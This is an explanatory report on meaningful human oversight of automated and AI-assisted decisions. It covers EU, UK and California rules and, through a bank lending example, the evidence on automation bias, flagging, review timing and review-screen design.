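Regulators have an easier task when no one reviews a decision. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that received the original complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report, Uber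 said it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews. If the appeal depends on those reviews, the courts may have to decide whether the reviews had any real influence on the decisions.

In the **United Kingdom**, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply retroactively. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling.

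The Act doesn't define "meaningful". Article 22D allows the Secretary of State to make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on which cases count as meaningful involvement. The regulations could state, for example, whether signing off a credit score counts.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* also sets separate rules for the intelligence services, under which a decision is entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A loan officer with two buttons has that opportunity. But Parliament used a different and apparently stricter test for ordinary organisations, so having the buttons is unlikely to be enough for the bank.

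The draft guidance the ICO published in March 2026 is currently the best guide to what "meaningful" requires. Its five criteria include considering the relevant data, so the bank can't rely on an officer who could in theory refuse to sign but has no information to base a refusal on.

The draft still seems to be the ICO's latest version. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the regulator will withdraw the older guidance once it finalises the new text, which will also inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The ICO has had a duty to prepare that code since 12 May 2026, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. The ICO had indicated that the final guidance would follow in the summer, and the code was not expected to take effect until 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant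 cases, so it will carry more weight than the guidance. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still described the code as forthcoming on 9 November 2026.

The California Privacy Protection Agency defines human involvement in binding rules. These cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those on lending, housing and employment. The rules do not apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

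The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part. Businesses must notify people before using it, explain on request how they used it and generally let people opt out. In some cases, they can offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead of an opt-out. The definition is more precise than the UK's statutory wording, but it doesn't cover how long a reviewer needs or what happens to one who disagrees.

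### The loan officer who sees only a score

Suppose the bank's officer has formal authority to reject the system's recommendation, but her screen shows only the applicant's score, and she follows the recommendation. The table applies each set of rules to her case, assuming that the loan decision is significant and that the rules cover the bank.

| Rule | Does her approval count? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
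| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Her approval doesn't affect whether the system is high-risk. | Once the duties apply, the provider must enable her to interpret the score, and the bank must give her the necessary training, authority and support. A bare score probably falls short. |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Almost certainly not, because she doesn't consider all the relevant data. | The bank needs an exception and must provide safeguards. If an outside agency produced the score, SCHUFA may bring the agency under Article 22 too. |
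| UK GDPR, Article 22A | No, on the ICO's draft test. | The bank may usually automate the decision, but it must provide the safeguards in Article 22C. |
| California's rules | No, because she doesn't analyse other relevant information. | The bank must give notice and access to information, and offer an opt-out or, where the rules allow it, a human appeal. |

The California result is partly hypothetical because the state's privacy statute exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. That information includes much of what a bank holds on loan applicants. An employer that showed its recruiters only a candidate's score couldn't use this exemption.

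Giving the officer the full file would help under every rule, but it wouldn't guarantee that her involvement counted if she still had ninety files to clear. The EU regulators' guidelines and California's definition both require the reviewer to actually consider the evidence, so a bank that left her no time to do so would have trouble relying on her involvement. The same would be true if she never used her authority because her manager punished overrides. In both cases, a regulator would have to rely on general words such as "authority" and "analyse", since none of these laws sets a minimum review time or expressly protects reviewers who disagree.

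The laws also differ on timing. Data protection law treats a decision as automated if no person was involved in taking it, so a bank's refusal is still automated if an officer reviews it a week after it was sent. Under the AI Act, reversing an output counts as one form of oversight. A bank operating in the EU could therefore have a monitoring arrangement that satisfies Article 14 of the AI Act and still need an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR for each automated refusal.

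### The choice under the UK rules

Under the UK reform, the bank can either involve a person meaningfully in every significant decision or automate the decisions and provide safeguards. The GDPR restricts this choice more tightly. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the ICO describing the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

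If the bank automates, Article 22C requires it to give applicants information about the decisions taken about them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. To automate a decision that relies on sensitive data, such as health information, the bank needs the applicant's explicit consent, or a contractual or legal ground combined with a substantial public interest. It also can't automate a significant decision if its processing relies on recognised legitimate interests, a new UK legal basis that covers a set list of purposes.

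When a person reviews every decision, applicants can benefit without having to complain. An officer who reads the file may notice the parental leave before the refusal goes out. But the bank has to pay for enough officers to do this properly. If their review turns out to be a formality, as the ICO found with some recruiters, the bank will have made automated decisions without the safeguards the law requires, while believing that the rules didn't apply.

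Automating openly can be a better use of a small team. Officers can spend their time on applicants who object, and those applicants can supply information the system never had. This partly avoids Bainbridge's problem of asking people to check a computer using the computer's own inputs. Open automation doesn't help an applicant who accepts a wrong refusal because she assumes the bank knows best. An applicant who does object may still get the money too late to use it.

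The appeal can also become a formality. Article 22C requires "human intervention" but doesn't say it must be "meaningful". Elsewhere, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* requires the police to reconsider an automated decision with "meaningful human involvement" if they took it without the usual safeguards for reasons such as public security. A bank might argue from this difference that a quick second signature is enough on appeal. That would be hard to reconcile with the applicant's right to contest the decision, because she can't effectively contest it before someone who has no power to change it or doesn't read what she sends.

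A bank that can't staff a real review of every file should therefore automate its decisions openly instead of having officers sign off on them without a real review. If it does review every file but isn't sure the review would pass the ICO's test, it can offer the Article 22C safeguards anyway. Applicants could then challenge a refusal that an officer had signed without reading the file.

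## Deciding which AI decisions need a person, and at what point

A single AI system usually affects several decisions, and they don't all need the same oversight. A bank's lending system might remind applicants about missing payslips, grant loans, refuse them and hold payments that look fraudulent. If loan officers have to approve every reminder, they have less time for the refusals. The bank therefore has to choose whether and when to involve a person in each type of decision, within legal limits.

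### Listing and rating the decisions

The bank first lists every point at which an AI output changes what happens to someone. The list should include steps that staff don't think of as decisions, such as sorting applications into a queue. The ICO's recruitment case shows how much such sorting can decide. For each entry, the bank notes what the AI produces and what happens if nobody intervenes. It then rates the decision on five things:

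- Severity: how badly a wrong output could hurt someone.
- Reversibility: whether the bank can undo a mistake before serious harm follows.
- Volume: how many of these decisions the system makes.
- Speed: how soon the decision has to take effect.
- Visibility of errors: whether a competent person with the available evidence could tell that an output is wrong.

Wu and colleagues use three of these properties, which they call stakes, reversibility and verifiability, to decide how much work to hand to an AI agent. They would delegate more where people can easily inspect the output and recover from errors, and where the stakes are limited. Volume and speed also matter because they limit how many cases a person can read before the decision takes effect.

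Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose a simpler scheme in which an organisation assesses the risk of each use and matches it to one of the three oversight models. Low-risk systems have a human on the loop, and human control becomes stronger as the risk rises. A single risk level is easier to administer than five ratings, but it steers every serious decision towards human approval, even when the approver has no way to spot a mistake.

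The table shows how the bank might rate six uses of AI. The ratings are illustrative.

| AI output | Severity | Reversibility | Volume and speed | Can a person see an error? | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder about a missing payslip | Low | Easy | High volume, no hurry | Yes | Full automation |
| Small loan granted | Moderate | Partial, once the customer spends the money | High volume, same day | Partly, since defaults take months to appear | Automation with random sampling |
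| Loan refused | High | Good before the letter goes out, poor later | Moderate volume, can wait a day | Yes, with the full file | Review of flagged refusals, plus appeal |
| Payment held as suspected fraud | High for a stranded customer | Good, if staff act quickly | High volume, seconds | Only by asking the customer | Automatic hold with a fast appeal to a person |
| Customer's account closed | High | Poor | Low volume, can wait | Yes, after hearing the customer | Approval of every case |
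| Judgement from a phone call that an applicant is lying | High | Poor | Any | No | No AI |

The fraud hold and the account closure are both severe, but only the closure can wait for someone to approve it. The lie detector is the only use in the table that adding a person at any point wouldn't fix, because an officer listening to the same call couldn't tell whether the AI was right.

### What speaks for each placement

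When a person must approve every case, someone can intervene for each applicant before the decision takes effect. This suits decisions that are serious, rare and slow. At high volumes it becomes expensive, and reviewers who see mostly correct outputs tend to miss the wrong ones (the section on review design explains why).

When officers review only flagged cases, they can spend longer on each. A flag can come from a fixed rule, such as "every refusal above £10,000", or from the AI's confidence in its output. In TechTarget's *Humans and AI*, the researcher Michelle Vaccaro recommends letting a well-calibrated system handle the cases it is confident about and sending the uncertain ones to a person. The article also describes a consultancy that applied this principle when it built a confidence model for processing bank and tax statements. The weakness of relying on confidence is that nobody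 reviews the mistakes the system is confident about.

Random sampling does little for individual applicants, since most wrong decisions fall outside the sample. It does measure how often the AI is wrong, so a bank that relies on flags needs to sample the unflagged cases to find out which errors the flags miss.

An appeals process reserves loan officers' time for applicants who object. It misses wrong refusals that nobody contests, and it rarely catches loans approved by mistake, because hardly anyone appeals an approval.

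Full automation is the fastest and cheapest option. It makes sense when mistakes are minor and easy to undo, or when evidence shows that human review makes the results worse. The bank would still need to monitor the system's overall results.

Another option is not to use AI for the decision. This is the right choice when the AI is unreliable and nobody can spot its errors, or when the decision depends on judgement that a score can't express.

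### Do people and AI decide better together?

The usual case for human approval is that a person and an AI will catch each other's mistakes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this idea in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a pre-registered meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. They searched three databases and found the experiments in 74 papers that measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together.

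The researchers expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A negative value means the combination did worse than what it was compared with.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
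| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of people or AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It did worse in decision tasks, where participants chose among options or gave a number. In creation tasks, which called for open-ended content, the combination did better than either alone, but with only 34 effect sizes that gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

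Whether combining people with AI helped depended most on which was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. In classifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people reached 81% and the combination 90%. The researchers hypothesise that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so the results are directly relevant to human approval.

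*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a theoretical model. The people in the model treat the AI's advice as independent evidence even when it rests on information they already have. Once the AI is capable enough, using it alone works better than giving its advice to a person. If the person's information largely duplicates the AI's, this happens as soon as the AI is the better judge. If the overlap is moderate, the AI has to be better by some margin. This gives the bank another reason to show its officers information beyond the system's inputs.

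The 2024 results cover experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with AI that classified or predicted rather than generated text. On average, combinations of people and deep learning systems performed about as well as the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.02), while combinations with simpler models performed much worse (−0.59).

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, they again did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (−0.35). AI agents found and screened the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. The overall pattern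 is more reliable because it matches the earlier analysis, which was done by hand on almost entirely different studies.

Individual studies vary a good deal around these averages. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, diagnostic accuracy was 85% or 82% with a language model, depending on whether the model or the clinician gave an opinion first, and 75% without one. The model alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the scores of clinicians who used it. By contrast, in *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran 24 matches of a question-answering game in which 23 expert players chose when to rely on AI agents, and the teams beat both the experts alone and the agents alone.

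These results don't settle whether the bank should have officers approve loans. A loan decision resembles the tasks in which human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone, but the experiments mostly measured average accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues note that people may still be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious mistakes. And if the bank has ruled out full automation for legal or ethical reasons, the relevant comparison is with officers working alone, and combinations usually outperform people working alone.

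### Do flags find the right cases?

Dividing the work might avoid some of these losses, because people would decide only the cases where they are likely to do better than the AI. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis fixed such a division in advance. In one, a model classified an image when its confidence was higher than the confidence predicted for a person, and people classified the rest. This approach was 84% accurate, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but they warn that this comparison can't show that the division caused the improvement.

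A larger test was less encouraging. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected answers from more than 420 people and from GPT-5-mini, a small language model, to questions on knowledge, long documents and deception. Using confidence scores to choose between the human and AI answers raised accuracy from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%. One reason for the small gain is that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the items. Another is that the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so its confidence was a poor guide to where it needed help.

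Even on the questions where the model was least confident, it got 37.7% right, while people working without help got 28.4%. The participants were recruited online, and a trained loan officer reading familiar documents should do better. But a case that is hard for the AI may also be hard for the officer. Gor and colleagues, whose players were experts, also found that the AI's stated confidence was nearly useless when the player and the AI disagreed.

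The bank should therefore test its flags on past cases before relying on them. It could also base some flags on known gaps in the system, such as a sudden change in income, instead of on the system's confidence. It should later tell officers whether their decisions were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis, tentatively links this kind of feedback to better results when people and AI work together.

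### An example with 10,000 decisions

Suppose the bank's AI makes 10,000 decisions a month and gets 4% of them wrong. Without review, 400 decisions are wrong and 9,600 are right.

The bank now has officers review every case for three minutes. They catch half of the 400 errors, which leaves 200, but they also wrongly overturn 2% of the correct decisions, which adds 192. The review takes 500 staff hours and reduces the number of wrong decisions from 400 to 392.

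Alternatively, the system flags 1,000 cases that contain 240 of the 400 errors. Officers spend 12 minutes on each flagged case and catch 80% of the errors, leaving 48. They wrongly overturn 2% of the 760 correct decisions, which adds about 15. The 160 errors among the unflagged cases remain. This leaves about 223 wrong decisions and takes 200 staff hours.

| Arrangement | Catch rate | Wrong decisions left | Staff hours |
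|---|---|---|---|
| No review | – | 400 | 0 |
| Every case, 3 minutes each | 50% | 392 | 500 |
| Every case, 12 minutes each | 80% | 272 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 flagged cases with 240 errors, 12 minutes each | 80% | 223 | 200 |
| 1,000 flagged cases with 120 errors, 12 minutes each | 80% | 322 | 200 |
| 1,000 cases picked at random, with 40 errors, 12 minutes each | 80% | 387 | 200 |

Reviewing every case for 12 minutes takes ten times as long as reviewing the flagged ones and still leaves more wrong decisions. The reason is that review does harm as well as good. If *e* is the share of wrong decisions in a group of cases, *c* the catch rate and *w* the share of correct decisions that officers wrongly overturn, review reduces the number of wrong decisions only when

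*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*).

If reviewers catch 80% of the AI's errors and wrongly override 2% of its correct decisions, review helps only when the AI is wrong in more than about 2.4% of cases. The AI is wrong in 24% of the flagged cases. It is wrong in 1.8% of the unflagged cases, so reviewing those as well would add about 49 wrong decisions and take another 1,800 hours.

How well brief review of every case works depends heavily on how often officers overturn correct decisions. If they overturn 1% of them, 296 decisions end up wrong. If they overturn 3%, 488 end up wrong, which is worse than no review. Reviewing every case is also less useful when the AI is more accurate. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, the same brief review increases the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 248.

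The flagged arrangement depends most on the catch rate, and Xu and colleagues' findings suggest that 80% could be too high. If officers catch only a fifth of the errors in flagged cases, about 367 wrong decisions remain.

Flagging also leaves 160 wrong decisions that no officer has seen. A random sample of 500 unflagged cases would contain about nine of them, and reviewing it would take another 100 hours at 12 minutes per case. This would correct few errors, but the bank could use the results to estimate how many the flags miss and perhaps learn what they have in common. Applicants affected by these 160 decisions would still need a way to appeal.

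The example counts every mistake equally, although wrongly refusing an applicant and wrongly granting a loan harm different people in different ways. If wrongful refusals matter more, the bank can give them more weight or have officers review only refusals. It should also count all the work that review creates. Wu and colleagues warn that an AI can appear to save time when it has only shifted the work to checking outputs, handling exceptions and repairing mistakes.

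### When oversight excuses a bad system

The bank can do this arithmetic only if it knows how many errors its officers catch. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that governments have demanded human oversight without this kind of evidence. He examined 41 policy documents, including 23 proposed or enacted laws, and compared the oversight they call for with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people can't reliably provide that oversight.

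Some of his evidence comes from American courts, where judges see a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Judges often overrode the algorithm, but mostly to detain people it had recommended releasing. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The judges had real authority and used it, but their overrides introduced new errors and bias.

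Green's larger objection is that requiring human oversight can make a faulty system look acceptable. Officials who would never let an unreliable algorithm decide alone may adopt it once a person has to sign off on its decisions, even if that does nothing to fix the algorithm. The requirement also shifts blame to frontline staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. So did the police chief, although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

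Green proposes that an agency justify a system before using it. The agency would first ask whether an algorithm should be involved in the decision, which depends on how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much discretion the decision needs. A trustworthy algorithm could make decisions that need little discretion. If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion, people alone should decide. In the other cases, people would decide by default, and the agency would involve the algorithm only if research showed a benefit.

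The agency would then have to show that the proposed oversight works. Green suggests running experiments first with laypeople, to find obvious problems, and then with the staff who will use the system, as well as monitoring after launch. The public or an elected body would review the agency's report before the system went live.

A private bank can follow all of this procedure except having a city council approve its plans. Before launch, it could give officers several hundred old applications with known outcomes, have some officers decide with the AI and some without it, and compare the results. This would take little time compared with 500 hours of ineffective review every month.

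The proposal sets a demanding standard, and a poor manual process could stay in place while the organisation gathers the evidence to meet it. This is a real concern because, in the meta-analyses, people with AI generally outperformed people without it. But the meta-analyses don't show whether those people can stop the AI's mistakes, which is Green's other question. His article cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Oversight can work in a particular setting, which is a good reason to test it in the setting where it will be used.

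### The case for a person who hears the exceptions

Fairness, as well as accuracy, is a reason to involve a person. An algorithm applies what it learned from past cases and can't detect when a new case calls for a different rule. Although Green has doubts about human oversight, he accepts that treating people justly as individuals requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context. He therefore rejects simply removing people and letting algorithms decide.

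Such a person can help in cases like that of the applicant whose income fell during parental leave. The bank could update its system to account for parental leave once it noticed the problem, but the next unusual applicant might have spent a year caring for a parent or recovering from an accident. An officer can ask why the income fell, understand the answer and decide whether it matters. The applicant also gets to explain herself to someone who can change the outcome.

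This argument supports a narrower role than approving every case. The officer needs time for conversations and the authority to make exceptions, which she is unlikely to have with ninety files a day. But confident applicants may explain themselves better than equally deserving ones, and Green's evidence on judges shows that discretion can introduce bias. The bank would have to check whether similar applicants receive similar exceptions.

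### Can review come later, or from a second AI?

The Global Privacy Assembly, an international forum of data protection regulators, holds that people should normally review AI decisions before they can cause harm. It adopted a resolution on human oversight in Seoul in September 2025, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Global Privacy Assembly 2025* (2025), a notice listing the meeting's results. The US Federal Trade Commission abstained.

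The Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025) states that oversight is unlikely to be meaningful if people can seek recourse only after a decision has affected them. The regulators suggest that systems automatically flag decisions above a certain risk for human intervention before they take effect. They also want reviewers to have enough time, a reasonable workload and no fear of repercussions, which most published guidance leaves out. Reviewers could also ask the affected person questions where appropriate.

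Palmer (2026), in *The red flag for AI?*, disputes the regulators' position on timing. Palmer, who runs cyber defence for a small island state, argues that having a person check each decision in advance gives up the speed that makes AI useful. He compares this to a British law of 1865 that required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled vehicle. He instead recommends testing before launch, live monitoring, automatic cut-offs that halt a system that goes wrong, quick correction of mistakes and review by a different AI model. His essay is an opinion piece and presents no data.

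The Global Privacy Assembly and Palmer disagree mainly about how many decisions need a person. The Assembly accepts that nobody can monitor each decision when a system makes too many too quickly, and it suggests analysing samples instead. Palmer would keep a person who can hear the applicant and change the outcome for a small class of decisions that seriously affect an individual. The two sides therefore differ over decisions such as loan refusals, which are serious but numerous.

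Whether a decision's effects can be reversed is a better guide to when a person should review it than whether the review comes before or after the decision. The regulators object to recourse that comes after a decision takes effect, but a bank can often delay the effects. It could send a provisional refusal, give the applicant two weeks to respond and have an officer consider the response before the refusal becomes final. The bank would also need a faster process for urgent cases. Where the effects are immediate and lasting, as when a bank closes someone's only account, a later correction can't replace prior review.

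The case for using a second AI as a reviewer depends on it making different mistakes from the first. Xu and colleagues caution that AI overseers may share blind spots with the systems they monitor. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues used a model from a different family to audit their AI agents, but acknowledge that such models may still make similar errors. The bank would have to measure the second AI's catch rate and wrong overrides, as it would an officer's, and use the same formula to determine whether its review helps.

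A second AI may be more useful for choosing which cases an officer sees. The bank can refer an applicant to an officer when two different models disagree, which may work better than relying on one model's confidence score. If both models favour refusal and no officer looks at the case, the refusal is still legally an automated decision, and the bank must provide the safeguards the law requires for such decisions.

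## Designing a review step that catches errors

Sending the right refusals to a loan officer helps applicants only if she notices which ones are wrong. The example of 1,000 flagged cases assumed that officers with twelve minutes per file would catch 80% of the errors. Whether they can depends a good deal on what the screen shows and in what order, and on how many files are waiting.

### How a competent reviewer approves a wrong answer

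A loan applicant's income fell because she was on parental leave. The system recommends refusal, and the officer sees the recommendation before opening the file. It acts as an anchor, a first answer that biases later judgements towards it. Without it, the officer would have asked whether the applicant can repay. Instead, the officer looks for something wrong with the refusal, and the fall in income seems to justify it.

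The officer also has little reason to expect a mistake. If the system is wrong in 4% of cases, she would be right 96% of the time by approving everything. If she spends twelve minutes on every file, she comes across an error once every five hours on average. After a long run of correct outputs, she learns that checking closely rarely turns up an error. Good flags help with this too, because 24% of the recommendations in the flagged group are wrong, so she meets an error there about every 50 minutes.

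Many systems now add a written rationale. "Reduced income over the past twelve months indicates elevated repayment risk" reads like a note from a colleague, and a reviewer can't tell from its tone that the system had no data on the leave. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes people more likely to accept wrong outputs, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

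Disagreeing with the refusal also takes more effort than accepting it, which takes one click. The reviewer has to open the payslips, perhaps phone the applicant and, at this bank, write a justification for the manager. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can make this worse by rewarding staff for accepting AI outputs quickly.

A heavy workload makes all of these problems worse. A reviewer who checks ninety files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has five minutes for each, with no breaks. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey showed that people are especially likely to skip independent checks of automated advice when they are under cognitive load.

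A bank that deals with only one of these causes may see little improvement. Officers given more time are still anchored by the recommendation, and hiding the recommendation does little to help an officer who has five minutes to read a file.

### What reviewers did when the AI was wrong

Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each, first alone and then with an AI system that looked up and cited medical texts. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong; the physician kept the right answer in 31. Nobody got a second attempt without the AI, so some of the gain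 may have come from thinking again.

Pathologists were misled less often in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), which reports a randomised trial comparing diagnoses with and without AI. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 met the paper's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. That definition covers only cases in which the AI made the diagnosis less accurate, so the pathologists may not have caught all of the other 108 errors. Still, the trial shows that skilled people can work with a mostly accurate system without accepting everything it suggests.

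Planting errors in AI advice gives a clearer test of whether reviewers catch them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues asked 44 physicians in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically, and they could choose whether to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received advice with errors planted in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may reflect the benefit of correct advice in those three cases rather than harm from the errors.

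An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) produced a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
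|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The researchers invented the suggestions, and 12 errors in 40 is a high rate, so the figures can't be used to predict how often radiologists would go wrong with a real product.

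Hiring and lending are closer to the bank's situation. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people recruited online four minutes to choose three of five candidates for a job. Two white and two non-white candidates were equally qualified, and the fifth was unqualified. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control their racial bias. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants favoured neither group. When the AI recommended only white candidates for high-status jobs, participants chose mostly white candidates about 90% of the time. When it recommended only non-white candidates for these jobs, they favoured non-white candidates about as often. In some conditions, the recommendations swayed even participants who rated them as poor.

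No single choice in that experiment was a mistake, because the four candidates were equally good. The bias appeared only across many choices, so a person reviewing one shortlist had no error to catch. Redesigning the review screen won't fix this, so the bank still needs someone to check the pattern of refusals.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, mostly from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). Participants chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan, and their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed. Some worked alone, some with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some with a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The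 researchers told the last group that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate.

Participants were equally likely to follow either AI, and they didn't follow either often. Even when the AI clearly graded one applicant higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although following the AI would have earned most of them more money. The study calls this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Yet the generic AI shifted choices against women and Italians. Participants often overrode it without filtering out its discrimination, so a high override rate doesn't show that reviewers are catching the errors that matter.

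In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override. A bank could provide this in writing, for example by telling officers that a temporary fall in income with a documented cause is a reason to override the score.

### Treating oversight as a separate job

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, the framework by Gaube and colleagues, separates the task from its oversight. At the bank, the task layer consists of the lending decision, the scoring system, the officer who uses it and the lending rules. The oversight layer consists of noticing when any of this goes wrong and stepping in. It has its own goals, staff, tools and organisation, though one person can work in both layers.

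The loan officer oversees the AI's work, but the bank sets her targets only for lending. It counts the files she clears and sets aside no time for catching errors. If the bank makes oversight a separate written task, it has to decide which errors she should catch, how long that takes and whom she tells when she keeps seeing the same mistake.

The framework treats monitoring as signal detection, in which a reviewer looks for cues that something is wrong. The cue has to be available, and she has to notice it and interpret it correctly. She then has to be able to intervene, and the intervention has to be feasible in the circumstances. Review of the parental leave case could fail at any of these points. The employer's letter might be in another database, or on page six of a scanned file. The officer might read it and not realise that the applicant is back on full salary. Or she might understand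 the problem and still sign, because an override takes twenty minutes and she has forty files left.

Each failure needs a different remedy, so the bank should find out which one it has before it buys a new interface.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

The most direct way to deal with anchoring is to have the officer record her own decision before the system shows its recommendation. This is one type of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think about a case before they can rely on the AI.

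Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of presenting an AI's suggestions with 199 participants. People had to ask for the suggestion, wait for it, or make a decision before seeing it. These designs reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with simply showing an explanation, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

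The low ratings matter in a workplace because staff who dislike a step find ways around it. An officer in a hurry can meet the requirement without forming a judgement if she enters "refuse" for every file and leaves it unchanged when the recommendation appears.

Other studies suggest that answering before seeing the AI's answer offers limited protection. All the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues had recorded their own answers first, but they still gave up 17 of 48 correct ones when the AI disagreed. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who gave their opinion before the model were no more accurate than those who gave it afterwards.

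Still, recording an officer's answer both before and after she sees the AI's also lets the bank see which cases she changed her mind about and check whether the changes were improvements. It gives officers regular practice at judging files unaided, too. Deciding a case from scratch takes time, so the bank should ask for this on flagged refusals but not on payslip reminders.

### Showing sources, and what is missing

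An officer can't check a claim about income without seeing the payslip. But showing sources can make a wrong answer more convincing. Chanda and colleagues found this when they asked physicians to judge whether each cited text supported the AI's answer.

| Situation | No citation seemed to support the AI | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
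| Physician right, AI wrong: kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer when they saw no support for it in the sources, but usually gave in when a source seemed to support it. The exact percentages are uncertain because the second finding rests on only 48 decisions and the researchers didn't assign good or bad citations at random. Some of these questions may have been more confusing than others.

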